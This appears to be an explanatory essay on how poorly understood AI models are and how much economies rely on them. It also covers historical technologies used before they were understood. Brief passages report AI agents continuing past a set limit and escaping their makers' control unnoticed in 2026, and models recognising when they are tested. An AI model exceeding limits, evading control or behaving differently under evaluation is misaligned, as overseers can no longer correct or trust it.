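It is poor evidence of why the agent carried on. The absence of the usual filters helps explain only why nothing stopped the agents. Training may have rewarded finishing tasks so strongly that the limit had little influence. The agent may have treated everything it met as part of the exercise, or the written note may have had no effect on what it did next. Each explanation would require a different fix.

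Without access to a model's activations, outside investigators have to work from records. In this case they left much of that work to other AI agents, so their account of what the opaque systems did depended partly on other opaque systems.

### The dispute over how legible networks are

Cammarata's essay appeared in October 2026, after a summer in which AI agents repeatedly escaped their makers' control, often without the companies noticing. MIT Technology Review interviewed him the day after the essay drew wide attention. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarised the magazine's account and several critics' replies.

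Cammarata, who now works at the AI start-up Goodfire, used to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space. The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cats and cars. He now thinks it was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also withdraws a finding he made with Olah in 2019, of a circuit that seemed to store the concept of a car among neurons for dogs so that later neurons could recover it. When he looked again, he found no later neurons that did so.

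Cammarata also ran new experiments on InceptionV1, where researchers had understood almost none of the neurons in the last layer. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to its design, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In smaller networks, a neuron covered a broader concept, such as cars in general, while larger networks had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

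He explains most of the remaining oddities by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new functions from its existing ones during training. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these functions were unrelated.

Cammarata studied Qwen3-32B, a language model whose weights anyone can download. He estimates that about 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for much larger models.

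The critics were not persuaded that this changes much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

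The figures of 90% and 0.01% can both be true because they measure different things. Suppose a simple network has two layers of 1,000 neurons each, and every neuron in one layer is connected to every neuron in the other, making a million connections. Researchers who can identify what 900 neurons in each layer do have labelled 90% of the neurons. If they can say what 100 of the connections contribute, they have explained 0.01% of the connections.

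Labels are also less useful for explaining whole decisions than for explaining single neurons. If a decision depends on 20 neurons, and researchers have an independent 90% chance of understanding each one, they have only about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of understanding all 20.

The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. This neuron has one job if the weak responses are ignored, but may have several if they are included. When he looked only at strong responses in small samples, about 97% of neurons seemed to have jobs that belonged together. He warns readers not to take any single score too seriously.

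A second post from Goodfire, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), offers a more objective measure. The post reports that when Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model, the loss rose by only 2.9%. The model therefore seems to rely mostly on a small part of its network at any moment, which would make inspection much easier. But the loss is an average over a great deal of text, so a small rise could hide large errors in a few unusual cases. testingthewaters points out that people took up this research partly to explain harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. It is also unclear whether the results apply to the leading companies' own models, whose designs are secret.

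Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying the company or working with it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But others can easily check his claims about open models. If he is right, researchers could save a lot of effort by studying a network's neurons directly, without first translating them into features. They would still have to show that their labels predict what a model does in cases they have not examined.

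### Which kinds of understanding have grown

Knowledge of the internal mechanism has grown most. In the earlier example of the bank's summary that left out a note about early repayment, the developer could have done little more in 2023 than rerun the model with different wording. By the end of 2026, it could read out the concepts the model represented as it processed the note, guess why the note was left out, and alter the activations to test that guess. The developer might find the cause this way but could not count on it, and would struggle to say how many other summaries the same cause had affected.

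Researchers have made less progress in understanding the principles of training. They can sometimes trace a strange behavior to bad data once the behavior has appeared, as with the answers in Russian, but they still cannot predict from a training set which behaviors a model will learn. Cammarata's account of how neurons acquire their functions would be an advance if correct, though he presents it as a working hypothesis.

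It is less clear whether developers know more than before about how their models behave. They run more tests and can now sometimes detect when a model recognises that it is being tested. But models have also become better at recognising tests and at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so a test that finds no problems may be weaker evidence than it was in 2023.

None of this research was designed to study the effects on society, so it has added little to that kind of understanding.

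## How much the economy relies on frontier AI, and how that is measured

The harm a poorly understood model can do depends on how much people rely on it. Central banks publish detailed figures on financial exposure, but figures on operational reliance, meaning how much work depends on AI, are much weaker, and most of them measure something else.

### How much money is riding on AI

In November 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told central bankers and finance officials that the world economy was "standing on one leg, on the AI leg". She said financial stability could suffer if that leg wobbled. Wilkins (2026), in *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*, links her warning to circular financing, in which AI companies fund their own customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends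 it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

Wilkins also cites an IMF estimate of more than $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt. He applies the figure to the circular deals, but the IMF may have been counting AI investment more broadly. Georgieva (2026) gave a clearer measure a month earlier in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*. The share of investment-grade bonds (the safer kind of company debt) issued by hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, rose from less than 1% to 10% over two years.

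The US Federal Reserve's November *Financial Stability Report* gives a much higher figure. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the report as showing that borrowing for advanced computing made up about 31% of this year's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 6% in 2023. The two figures are compatible because the Fed counts borrowing for advanced computing by any company, not just hyperscalers, and compares it with a smaller total that leaves out bonds issued by banks and other financial firms.

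By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing that year, about five times as much as in all of 2023. The Fed puts the outstanding public debt of this kind at more than $1.1 trillion. That figure excludes private loans, which are harder to count.

According to the most widely reported figure in the Fed's report, seven big technology companies have promised to pay more than $3 trillion that does not appear on their balance sheets as debt. More than $1 trillion of this is for leases they have signed but not yet started. The rest consists of take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a customer to pay whether or not it uses the service, and residual value guarantees, which cover a lender's loss if an asset such as a data centre sells for less than an agreed price.

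The $3 trillion is a maximum, and the Fed has not discounted payments due far in the future. A lease at $10 million a year for 15 years counts as $150 million, though at an interest rate of 5% those payments are worth only about $104 million today. The guarantees also cost nothing unless something goes wrong. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from company filings and found that most of it was for the companies' own leases and orders, while guarantees for other companies made up about 4%.

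The European Central Bank (ECB) used a different method and a slightly different list of companies, which included Anthropic, and arrived at more than $4 trillion. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the example of Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Meta financed it through a joint venture 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, so the full debt stayed off Meta's own balance sheet. The ECB warns that if earnings disappoint, companies would gradually have to recognise such debts, and their credit ratings would suffer.

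Investment on this scale may continue for years. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* presents economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than was spent on the railway, highway or telecommunications booms.

### Who would bear the losses

Fed governor Michael Barr discussed these findings in Milan on 16 November. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports that he was less worried about direct losses, because debt still pays for only a limited part of the boom and the largest banks have plenty of capital. He was more concerned that hedge funds, which borrow heavily to invest, might have to sell quickly if prices fell sharply, which would push prices down further. Hedge fund borrowing is at its highest since the Fed's data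 began in 2013, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the Fed's report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private lenders and utilities, though not all of that depends on AI. Life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the data-centre debt. Barr warned that sell-offs can be worse when "it is hard to know where risk resides". This opacity is quite unlike a neural network's, because companies could end it by publishing their contracts.

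So far, AI financing is less complex than the mortgage securities of 2008. In May, members of a New York Fed advisory panel saw no evidence of the complex layered structures that preceded earlier crises (panel minutes, 2026).

Financial professionals have become more worried about AI. The Fed asked 23 contacts at banks, brokers, funds and advisory firms to name the main risks to the financial system, and 20 of them, or 87%, mentioned AI, up from 50% in the spring. Their concerns varied. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists cyberattacks, complex financing and the chance that disappointing AI earnings would bring down share prices.

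### Whether the money is the real danger

On one view, the real danger is this financial exposure, and it would be just as great if developers could explain every weight in their models. In the telecommunications boom of the 1990s, for example, engineers understood fibre-optic cable very well, but companies laid far more of it than customers needed, and investors lost heavily. Barr made the same comparison, though he said the large cloud companies had not yet passed the telecommunications companies' total investment and borrowing.

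Economists disagree about how serious the exposure is. In October 2026, Chicago Booth Review published *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*, in which a panel of finance experts considered whether the bet on AI puts the wider economy at risk. Loretta Mester of the University of Pennsylvania thought it does, because hyperscalers dominate the stock market, have taken on more debt and depend on suppliers who fund their customers. Steve Kaplan of Chicago Booth agreed, but considered the risk well worth taking. John Cochrane of Stanford disagreed. He compared AI to the internet in 1999 and argued that the biggest dangers are those that hit many industries at once, such as wars and financial crises.

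The panel also considered whether circular financing adds to the risk. Darrell Duffie of Stanford said it makes the system more fragile. Campbell Harvey of Duke was uncertain, because Nvidia's loans to customers are small compared with its cash flow, whereas the equipment maker Lucent was much weaker when it lent to its customers in 1999. Jonathan Parker of MIT thought that chipmakers that finance their customers keep losses inside the industry and away from banks and pension funds.

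Parker's argument is sound for the part of the boom that suppliers finance, but that part seems fairly small. Barr put large technology companies' equity stakes in AI developers and cloud start-ups at more than $100 billion, while the public debt alone exceeds $1.1 trillion. Outside investors hold much of that debt, including insurers and bond funds, which hold its riskiest parts.

A collapse in AI investment is probably the more immediate danger, since investors have already committed the money and similar crashes have happened before. Opaque models could contribute to such a collapse. Georgieva names "unsettling incidents involving frontier models" among the events that could damage confidence. A serious fault that no developer could explain might frighten investors more than one with a known cause, because nobody would know which other models had it.

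Financial trouble could also disrupt the work of people who use AI. Barr said young AI companies will eventually need revenue from customers to replace the money they get from their suppliers. If the suppliers' money ran out before then, a company might close and withdraw its model, although a richer rival could buy it and keep the service running.

None of these sums measures how much work depends on AI today. Investors build data centres for the demand they expect, so exposure can grow for years before customers need the service.

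### What business surveys count

Official surveys are the best starting point because they include companies that do not use AI. For its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau contacts about 1.2 million businesses in rotation and publishes results every two weeks. It used to ask whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. In late 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, such as marketing or accounting. The share answering yes rose from roughly 10% to more than 17% within a few weeks, mostly because of the new wording.

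Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, runs an annual survey of businesses with at least ten employees. In 2025, 20% of them used at least one AI technology, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Among large businesses, the share was about 55%. These figures cannot be compared directly with the American ones because Eurostat leaves out the smallest businesses and counts older tools such as image recognition, which may not involve a frontier model.

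Both headline rates give a shop with ten staff the same weight as a bank with 50,000. Suppose an economy has ten companies with 1,000 employees each and 90 with five each. If only the ten large companies use AI, the rate of use is 10%, but those companies employ about 96% of the workers.

A bigger limitation is that yes-or-no answers don't measure how much a company relies on AI. A company that tried a chatbot once last week gives the same answer as one that uses a model to approve every payment.

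Another common measure is job exposure, which economists estimate by comparing the tasks in each job with what AI can do. Georgieva cites estimates that AI could affect about 40% of jobs worldwide and 60% in rich countries. Exposure indicates where reliance could develop, but it is weak evidence of where it already has.

### What usage records and spending add

AI companies can see how people use their models. In its Economic Index report of September 2025, Anthropic classified a sample of conversations by whether people handed over a whole task or worked through it with the model. Business customers who connected their own software to Claude handed over the whole task in 77% of cases, compared with about half for people using the chatbot. Delegation is a useful warning sign because a company that delegates whole tasks may stop employing people who can do them. But Anthropic has data only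 on its own customers, and it cannot tell whether anyone checked Claude's answers or could have managed without them.

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) covers a service that had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025. Only around 30% of their messages concerned work. The study left out business accounts, so it probably missed much of the use that matters most for operational reliance.

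Payment records show which companies value AI enough to pay for it. Ramp, an American company that issues business payment cards, reported that about 45% of its customers were paying for AI tools in autumn 2025. Its customers include many young technology companies, so the rate for all American businesses is likely to be lower. Payment records also omit free tools and any subscriptions that employees buy themselves.

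Spending on AI is a poor guide to reliance on it. A bank might pay €2,000 a month for a model that screens all its payments for fraud, and €200,000 a month for assistants that help its staff write emails. It could lose the assistants with little trouble, but without the screening it might have to stop making payments.

Most of these figures date from 2025, and people probably use AI more now. Newer figures of the same kind would still not show which work depends on AI.

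### What financial authorities monitor

Finance is further ahead than most industries in measuring its reliance on AI, because supervisors can demand information from banks. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities in the largest economies, reviewed their monitoring efforts in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. It found that most were still at an early stage. They relied largely on surveys and conversations with firms, used different definitions of AI, and had trouble judging how critical a particular AI service was to the firm using it.

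The Financial Stability Board suggests indicators for monitoring a bank's dependence on outside AI suppliers, such as how critical the service is, how few companies supply it and how easily the bank could replace it. These indicators come much closer to measuring reliance than adoption rates do, but the report does not estimate how large that reliance is.

Banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The ECB found that firms sharing a technology could face the same risks even if they used it for different tasks. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić lists "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" among the operational risks to companies and public authorities in his foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review*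 (2026).

### Whether opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes work

Amodei argued in 2025 that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes settings. If he was right, the economy may be less exposed than the growth in AI use suggests. Several cases from 2026 test his claim.

In a pilot that Utah announced in January 2026, an AI system renews patients' prescriptions without a visit to a doctor. It covers about 190 medicines and excludes drugs such as controlled substances. Doctors review the first renewals in each class of medicine.

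Utah allowed AI to prescribe despite its opacity, but did so cautiously. The pilot started with medicines that patients already take and left out some of the riskier ones, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend. The physicians' reviews should reveal common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. By the rule of three, 500 reviews without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 0.6%. The pilot also doesn't yet create much reliance on AI, since patients can still see a doctor if the system fails.

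AI companies also use their own models for research, including safety research. In Anthropic's work on turning activations into sentences, for example, researchers trained the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and had AI agents search for a flaw planted in another model.

A flaw that an audit misses can end up in a product that millions of people use. The researchers use their models for this work even though they know better than almost anyone how little they can explain about them. In this exercise they could check the agents' answer because they already knew what the flaw was, but a loan officer who reads a model's summary has no known answer to check it against. The example does not show what would happen if the agents disappeared, though researchers could probably do most of the work themselves, more slowly.

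The banks' use of AI for credit scoring is weaker evidence against Amodei than it seems, because "AI" in such surveys can include simple statistical models that people understand fairly well, like most of those in Narayanan and Kapoor's review. Barr still considers explanation an unsolved problem, and said in Milan that developers struggle to make their models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable".

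The cases suggest that opacity limits how people use AI in high-stakes work more than it deters them from using it. They cannot show how much more companies would use AI if they understood it better, because nobody records the projects that cautious managers turned down.

### Measuring the output that depends on AI

Adoption means that people use a system, whereas reliance depends on what would happen if they could not. To measure reliance, a company has to estimate how much of its work needs AI and how quickly it could do that work in another way. A simple version is

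output at risk = V × a × (1 − r),

where V is the value the company adds in a day, a is the share of that value that needs AI, and r is the share of the AI-dependent part that the company could recover within a set time by using a fallback. Value added is what a company's sales are worth minus what it paid other companies for materials and services.

Take a company that adds €100 million of value a day. If 30% of this needs AI, a complete outage affects €30 million. If staff or another system can restore 60% of the affected work within a day, they save €18 million, and the output at risk is

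€100 million × 0.30 × (1 − 0.60) = €12 million.

The measure can rank companies quite differently from a survey of adoption. Here are two imaginary companies that each add €100 million of value a day:

| | Law firm | Payments company |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who use AI | 90% | 5% |
| Value that needs AI | 10% | 60% |
| Part of that recoverable within a day | 90% | 20% |
| Output at risk | €1 million | €48 million |

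Almost everyone at the law firm uses AI, but mainly for drafts they could write themselves. Only a few engineers at the payments company use it, but they run a system that approves transactions, which no team of people could do fast enough by hand.

The time limit should suit the work. A day is reasonable for insurance claims, but an ambulance service would need to measure recovery in minutes. The measure overstates the loss when work is only delayed, as when an insurer catches up on its claims the following week. But if payments fail, shops lose sales that do not appear in the payments company's own value added, so adding up the figures for individual companies would understate the damage to the economy.

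The formula also assumes that the system stops working and that everyone notices. Suppose instead that the company's model keeps running but spoils 1% of the €30 million of work that needs it each day. That costs €300,000 a day, much less than the €12 million from the one-day outage, but if nobody notices for 90 days, the loss reaches €27 million. For faults like this, the time it takes to find them matters more than the time it takes to switch to a fallback, and opacity is likely to make them harder to find quickly.

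Companies know V from their accounts. They can estimate a by listing the tasks that use AI and asking what depends on each one. The only convincing way to find r is to switch the system off for a few hours and see what staff can do without it, as companies already do to test backup power. Real outages and withdrawals provide similar evidence without the planning.

### How concentrated the providers are

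Output at risk does not show how many companies would suffer at the same time. That depends partly on how many providers they use between them. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the market shares. If three providers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.

The index is 1 for a monopoly and approaches 0 when there are many small providers. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized providers that would give the same concentration, in this case about 2.6. This is lower than the actual number of providers, three, because one of them serves half the customers.

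Providers' shares of AI spending should reflect the work at risk. A provider could have 20% of all AI spending but 70% of the spending on software that approves payments, so its failure would do more damage than one would expect from its overall share.

Providers may also share suppliers. If the two largest providers in the example rent computers from the same cloud company, an outage there stops 80% of the market. Counting them as one raises the index to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, equivalent to about 1.5 providers. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. AI companies have few alternatives to Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia relies on a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, according to earlier research cited in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025). A halt in production at TSMC would not stop models already running on installed chips,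 but it would make those chips hard to replace.

Having several providers protects customers when one fails only if the others can take on its work. If the provider with half the market failed, the other two would immediately have to double their output. The New York Fed's panel described limited computing capacity as a near-term bottleneck, so the backup providers named in many customers' plans might be unable to serve them.

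### What nobody is counting

A company may depend on AI through its suppliers even if it buys none itself. Suppose a hospital uses no AI but has 20 essential suppliers, such as a payroll firm and a laboratory, and each has a 10% chance of being unable to work without a frontier model. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one supplier depends on such a model is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A survey of AI use could miss this dependence because the hospital would truthfully report that it uses none.

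Sheh and Geappen compare this with food, where manufacturers have to record the source and batch number of each ingredient so that they can trace a contaminated batch and recall the right products. Such records are still under development for AI. A tool that summarises meetings may combine a model from one company, adjustments by another, documents from several databases and software from a fourth supplier. Sheh and Geappen's classification helps a user list these suppliers and ask each one about its risks. That would be a good basis for measuring indirect reliance, but someone would still have to collect the answers from thousands of companies. Regulators could require the largest suppliers to disclose theirs.

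Employees also use AI without telling their employers. They may summarise work emails with a personal AI account, and the manager who fills in the survey doesn't know. Sometimes even the employee doesn't know. Sheh and Geappen describe a tablet for medical records that gets an AI-enhanced keyboard in an update, so a doctor may accept its suggested words in a patient's notes without realising that AI is involved. A company could find some of this use by checking its network traffic, but it would miss what people do on their own phones.

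Lost skills are probably the hardest to measure, because adoption figures do not change when skills disappear. In the earlier example, staff and other systems could restore 60% of the affected work within a day. If experienced staff leave over the next five years and that share falls to 30%, the output at risk rises from €12 million to €21 million, although the company uses the same amount of AI. The evidence on whether this is happening is only indirect. Georgieva cites IMF research that found employers' demand for workers in the Asia-Pacific region had fallen by about 10% in occupations highly exposed to AI. Fewer people may therefore be learning that work, but the fall in demand does not show how well the remaining workers could do it without AI.

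## Earlier technologies that were used before they were understood

Long before AI, people depended on technologies that nobody could explain. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of an English mine in 1712, but the French engineer Sadi Carnot did not publish the first theory of what limits such engines until 1824. If Amodei's word "unprecedented" means only that people are using a technology before they can explain it, he is wrong. He could still be right in a narrower sense, such as about how the technology fails or how quickly it changes.

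### Steam boilers

Carnot's theory concerned how much work an engine can get from its fuel. It did not explain why boilers burst, which was what killed people. For a long time this hardly mattered. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports that 18th-century boilers rarely ran above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. After a century with a good record, boilers became dangerous because people changed how they ran them. Engineers raised the pressure above 30 pounds, and thousands of businesses bought the new boilers, often putting untrained people in charge of them. Some attendants laid bricks on the safety valve to get more pressure.

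Recorded deaths from boiler explosions in Britain rose from three in the first decade of the 19th century to 209 in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s. Better records and wider use explain part of the rise, but from about 1840 deaths grew faster than the horsepower in use.

Nobody could overlook a boiler explosion, and the damage was local. The 483 explosions of the 1860s killed an average of about 1.5 people each. Even so, Britain learned slowly from them. Until the 1880s the only official inquiry was a coroner's inquest, held only if someone had died, and the jurors rarely knew anything about boilers. They almost always returned a verdict of accidental death, which the engineer William Fairbairn said owners took "as a licence for a repetition of neglect".

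The best figures come from American river steamboats. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives yearly rates of boiler explosions that average about 44 per billion person-miles in 1825–29, 9 in 1847–51 and 2.3 in 1853–60. But travel grew about 55-fold between 1825 and 1860, so the number of explosions did not fall. There were four in 1825 and six in 1860.

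Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the engine's main shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped, while the fire kept burning. As the water level dropped, the fire heated bare metal. A simple formula shows why that was so dangerous:

stress in the wall = pressure × radius ÷ thickness.

A typical river boiler was 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. At a steam pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, the stress in the wall was 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25 = 9,240 pounds per square inch. Sound wrought iron can bear roughly 50,000, so a boiler in good condition had plenty of margin. But iron loses most of its strength when red-hot, and rust thins the wall.

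Steamboat crews knew that low water in a boiler was dangerous, but not why. According to one popular theory, the water split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved this between 1831 and 1836 in experiments funded by a federal grant, bursting some of its test boilers in a quarry. By about 1850, many boats had a separate pump, nicknamed the "doctor", that kept water flowing to the boilers while the boat was docked. The pump protected crews whether or not they had read the research, and few had, since the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report.

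In 1838 Congress required safety inspections but gave inspectors no criteria, and Langlois and colleagues found no effect. An 1852 law made inspectors fill each boiler with water once a year and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working level. Inspectors could use this test without a theory of explosions, because a boiler that passed had withstood more than its working pressure. From 1853 to 1860 the explosion rate averaged about 63% below the level projected from the earlier trend. That estimate rests on eight years, and new pumps and better water gauges were spreading at the same time, so it is uncertain how much of the difference was due to the law. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government's research may have improved safety more than its rules did.

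Safety rules for factory boilers on land took longer. By the 1880s physicists had a mature theory of heat, yet more than 2,000 American boilers exploded in that decade, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported that explosions killed 259 people in 1880. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted rules for boilers, and ASME published a national code in 1915, nearly eighty years after the Franklin Institute's experiments. ASME reports that 49 of the 50 states have since written parts of the code into law.

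Boiler explosions are now extremely rare. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from ignorance* (2022) describes the progress as largely empirical for many decades, as designers and operators learned from accidents. Materials and welding also improved, so the boiler code probably explains only part of the decline in explosions.

### General anaesthesia

Anaesthesia is the best example of a technology that is safe to use even though no one can fully explain it. William Morton demonstrated ether in 1846. By 1900 researchers thought that anaesthetics worked by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. They later turned to channels in those membranes, and the review *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* says it is still unclear which of a drug's many targets matter most. *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction* (Yin, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion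 about how the drugs cause unconsciousness. More than 300 million patients a year have a general anaesthetic, according to a figure cited in *Windows to Consciousness*.

Anaesthesia used to be far more dangerous. *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012) combined 87 studies covering more than 21 million anaesthetics. Deaths due to anaesthesia alone fell from 357 per million before the 1970s to 52 in the 1970s and 1980s, and to 34 in the 1990s and 2000s. The rate fell by about 90% even though surgeons were operating on sicker patients.

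*Is Anesthesia Dangerous?* (Gottschalk, Van Aken and colleagues, 2011) reports a steeper fall in the death rate from anesthesia, from 640 per million in the 1940s to 4 per million, and attributes it to safety standards and better training. But the recent figure covers only patients without major illness, while the older one covers all patients. For patients with severe illness, the paper gives a recent rate of 270 per million.

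Many doctors credit patient monitoring in particular for the fall in the death rate. In the 1980s, Harvard hospitals set standards requiring a qualified anaesthetist to stay with the patient and check heart and breathing throughout, as *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care* recounts. American standards later added the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood by shining light through the skin. But the death rate was already falling steadily before the safety campaigns began, which weakens this explanation. The studies that Bainbridge and colleagues combined had too little detail to show what caused the fall.

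Randomised trials of the oximeter have not settled the matter either. In *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*, Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014) reviewed five trials with 22,992 patients. Staff who could see the readings caught and corrected low oxygen more often, but deaths did not differ. But at a rate of 34 anaesthetic deaths per million, one would expect fewer than one such death among all those patients. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50 deaths per million to 25 would need nearly two million people. The existing trials are too small to rule out that monitoring saved lives, and nobody can say what share of the improvement is due to it.

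Anaesthetists did not know how the drugs removed consciousness, but they could make them safer because they knew how patients died. For example, a patient may stop breathing, or their blood pressure may collapse. Anaesthetists can measure signs of both, often in time to give oxygen or reduce the dose. Steamboat crews could similarly check the water gauge. A bank has no comparable reading to watch when its model leaves a note out of a summary.

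The drugs have not become safe everywhere. In the 1990s and 2000s, the rate of deaths due solely to anaesthesia was 25 per million in highly developed countries and 141 per million in less developed ones, where it had not fallen since the 1970s and 1980s. Sicker patients may explain part of the difference. Training and equipment probably explain the rest. Both are expensive, and a country can use the same drugs without them.

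### Medicines, thalidomide and what a trial can show

Doctors can use a drug safely for decades without knowing how it works if they know when it becomes dangerous. Psychiatrists have treated bipolar disorder with lithium since 1949, and researchers still debate its mechanism. The effective dose is close to the toxic dose, so doctors monitor the level of lithium in patients' blood and adjust the dose.

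Thalidomide came into wide use before doctors understood that it could damage embryos. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and companies marketed it in dozens of countries as unusually safe. Many women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 children whose mothers took it in early pregnancy were born with severe defects, often of the arms and legs. The harm appeared months after the mother had taken a few tablets, and doctors took about four years to identify the cause and get the drug off the German market.

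The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of safety and never approved the drug. In 1962 Congress responded by requiring companies to show in well-controlled studies that a new drug works.

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lot who gets the drug. The two groups then differ only by chance in everything else, including causes of illness that nobody has thought of, so that

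effect of the drug ≈ average result with it − average result without it.

Researchers can measure this difference without knowing how the drug works, but only for the kinds of people and the outcomes they study. A perfect trial of thalidomide as a sleeping pill for men would have shown that it worked, but nothing about its effects on embryos. Users of a general-purpose AI model have the same problem whenever they give it a kind of work nobody has tested it on.

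Thalidomide later returned to medical use. American regulators approved it for a complication of leprosy in 1998 and for a blood cancer in 2006, with strict rules on pregnancy tests and contraception. Japanese researchers did not identify the protein through which it harms embryos until 2010, but doctors had already used it under these restrictions for years because they knew at what stage of pregnancy it caused harm.

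### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service with the British airline BOAC in May 1952. Engineers had known since the early railways about metal fatigue, in which repeated loads can slowly crack metal that would easily bear any one of them. The Comet's cabin stretched slightly each time the crew pressurised it, and de Havilland had underestimated the stress this put on the corners of the cabin's openings.

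On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC grounded its Comets. Engineers could not find the cause, so they modified every part they suspected, and flights resumed in March. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. Airlines grounded the Comet again, and the British government withdrew its certificate of airworthiness.

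Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment put a whole Comet airliner in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to simulate the pressure changes of flight. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including those the aircraft had already made. The two lost Comets had made about 1,290 and 900. Wreckage the navy raised off Elba confirmed that the cabin of the Comet lost there had failed from fatigue.

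De Havilland tested a section of the cabin for fatigue in mid-1953, when airlines were already flying the Comet, and the section survived about 18,000 cycles of pressure. But engineers had earlier loaded the same section to as much as twice the normal pressure to prove its strength. The overload slightly stretched the metal at the corners and left it more resistant to cracks than the metal in aircraft in service. An overpressure test like those used on boilers had therefore made the Comet's fatigue test misleading.

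Airlines could withdraw the Comet because they had few Comets and could put propeller aircraft on the same routes. The design also stayed the same while investigators worked, and a redesigned Comet began flying passengers across the Atlantic in 1958. AI investigators have an advantage over the Comet's investigators because they can rerun the version that failed as often as they like, if the developer has kept the model's weights and a record of its inputs. They may still be unable to find a cause as definite as a crack in metal.

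### Structured credit before 2008

In the cases so far, people lacked knowledge that would have protected them. The financial crisis of 2008 is different, because many specialists knew what was wrong with a model and used it anyway.

A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first, so the top tranche loses money only if a large part of the pool defaults. Rating agencies gave many top tranches AAA, their best grade. According to *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), by the statistician Nate Silver, Standard & Poor's predicted that 0.12% of AAA-rated CDOs would default over five years, but about 28% defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

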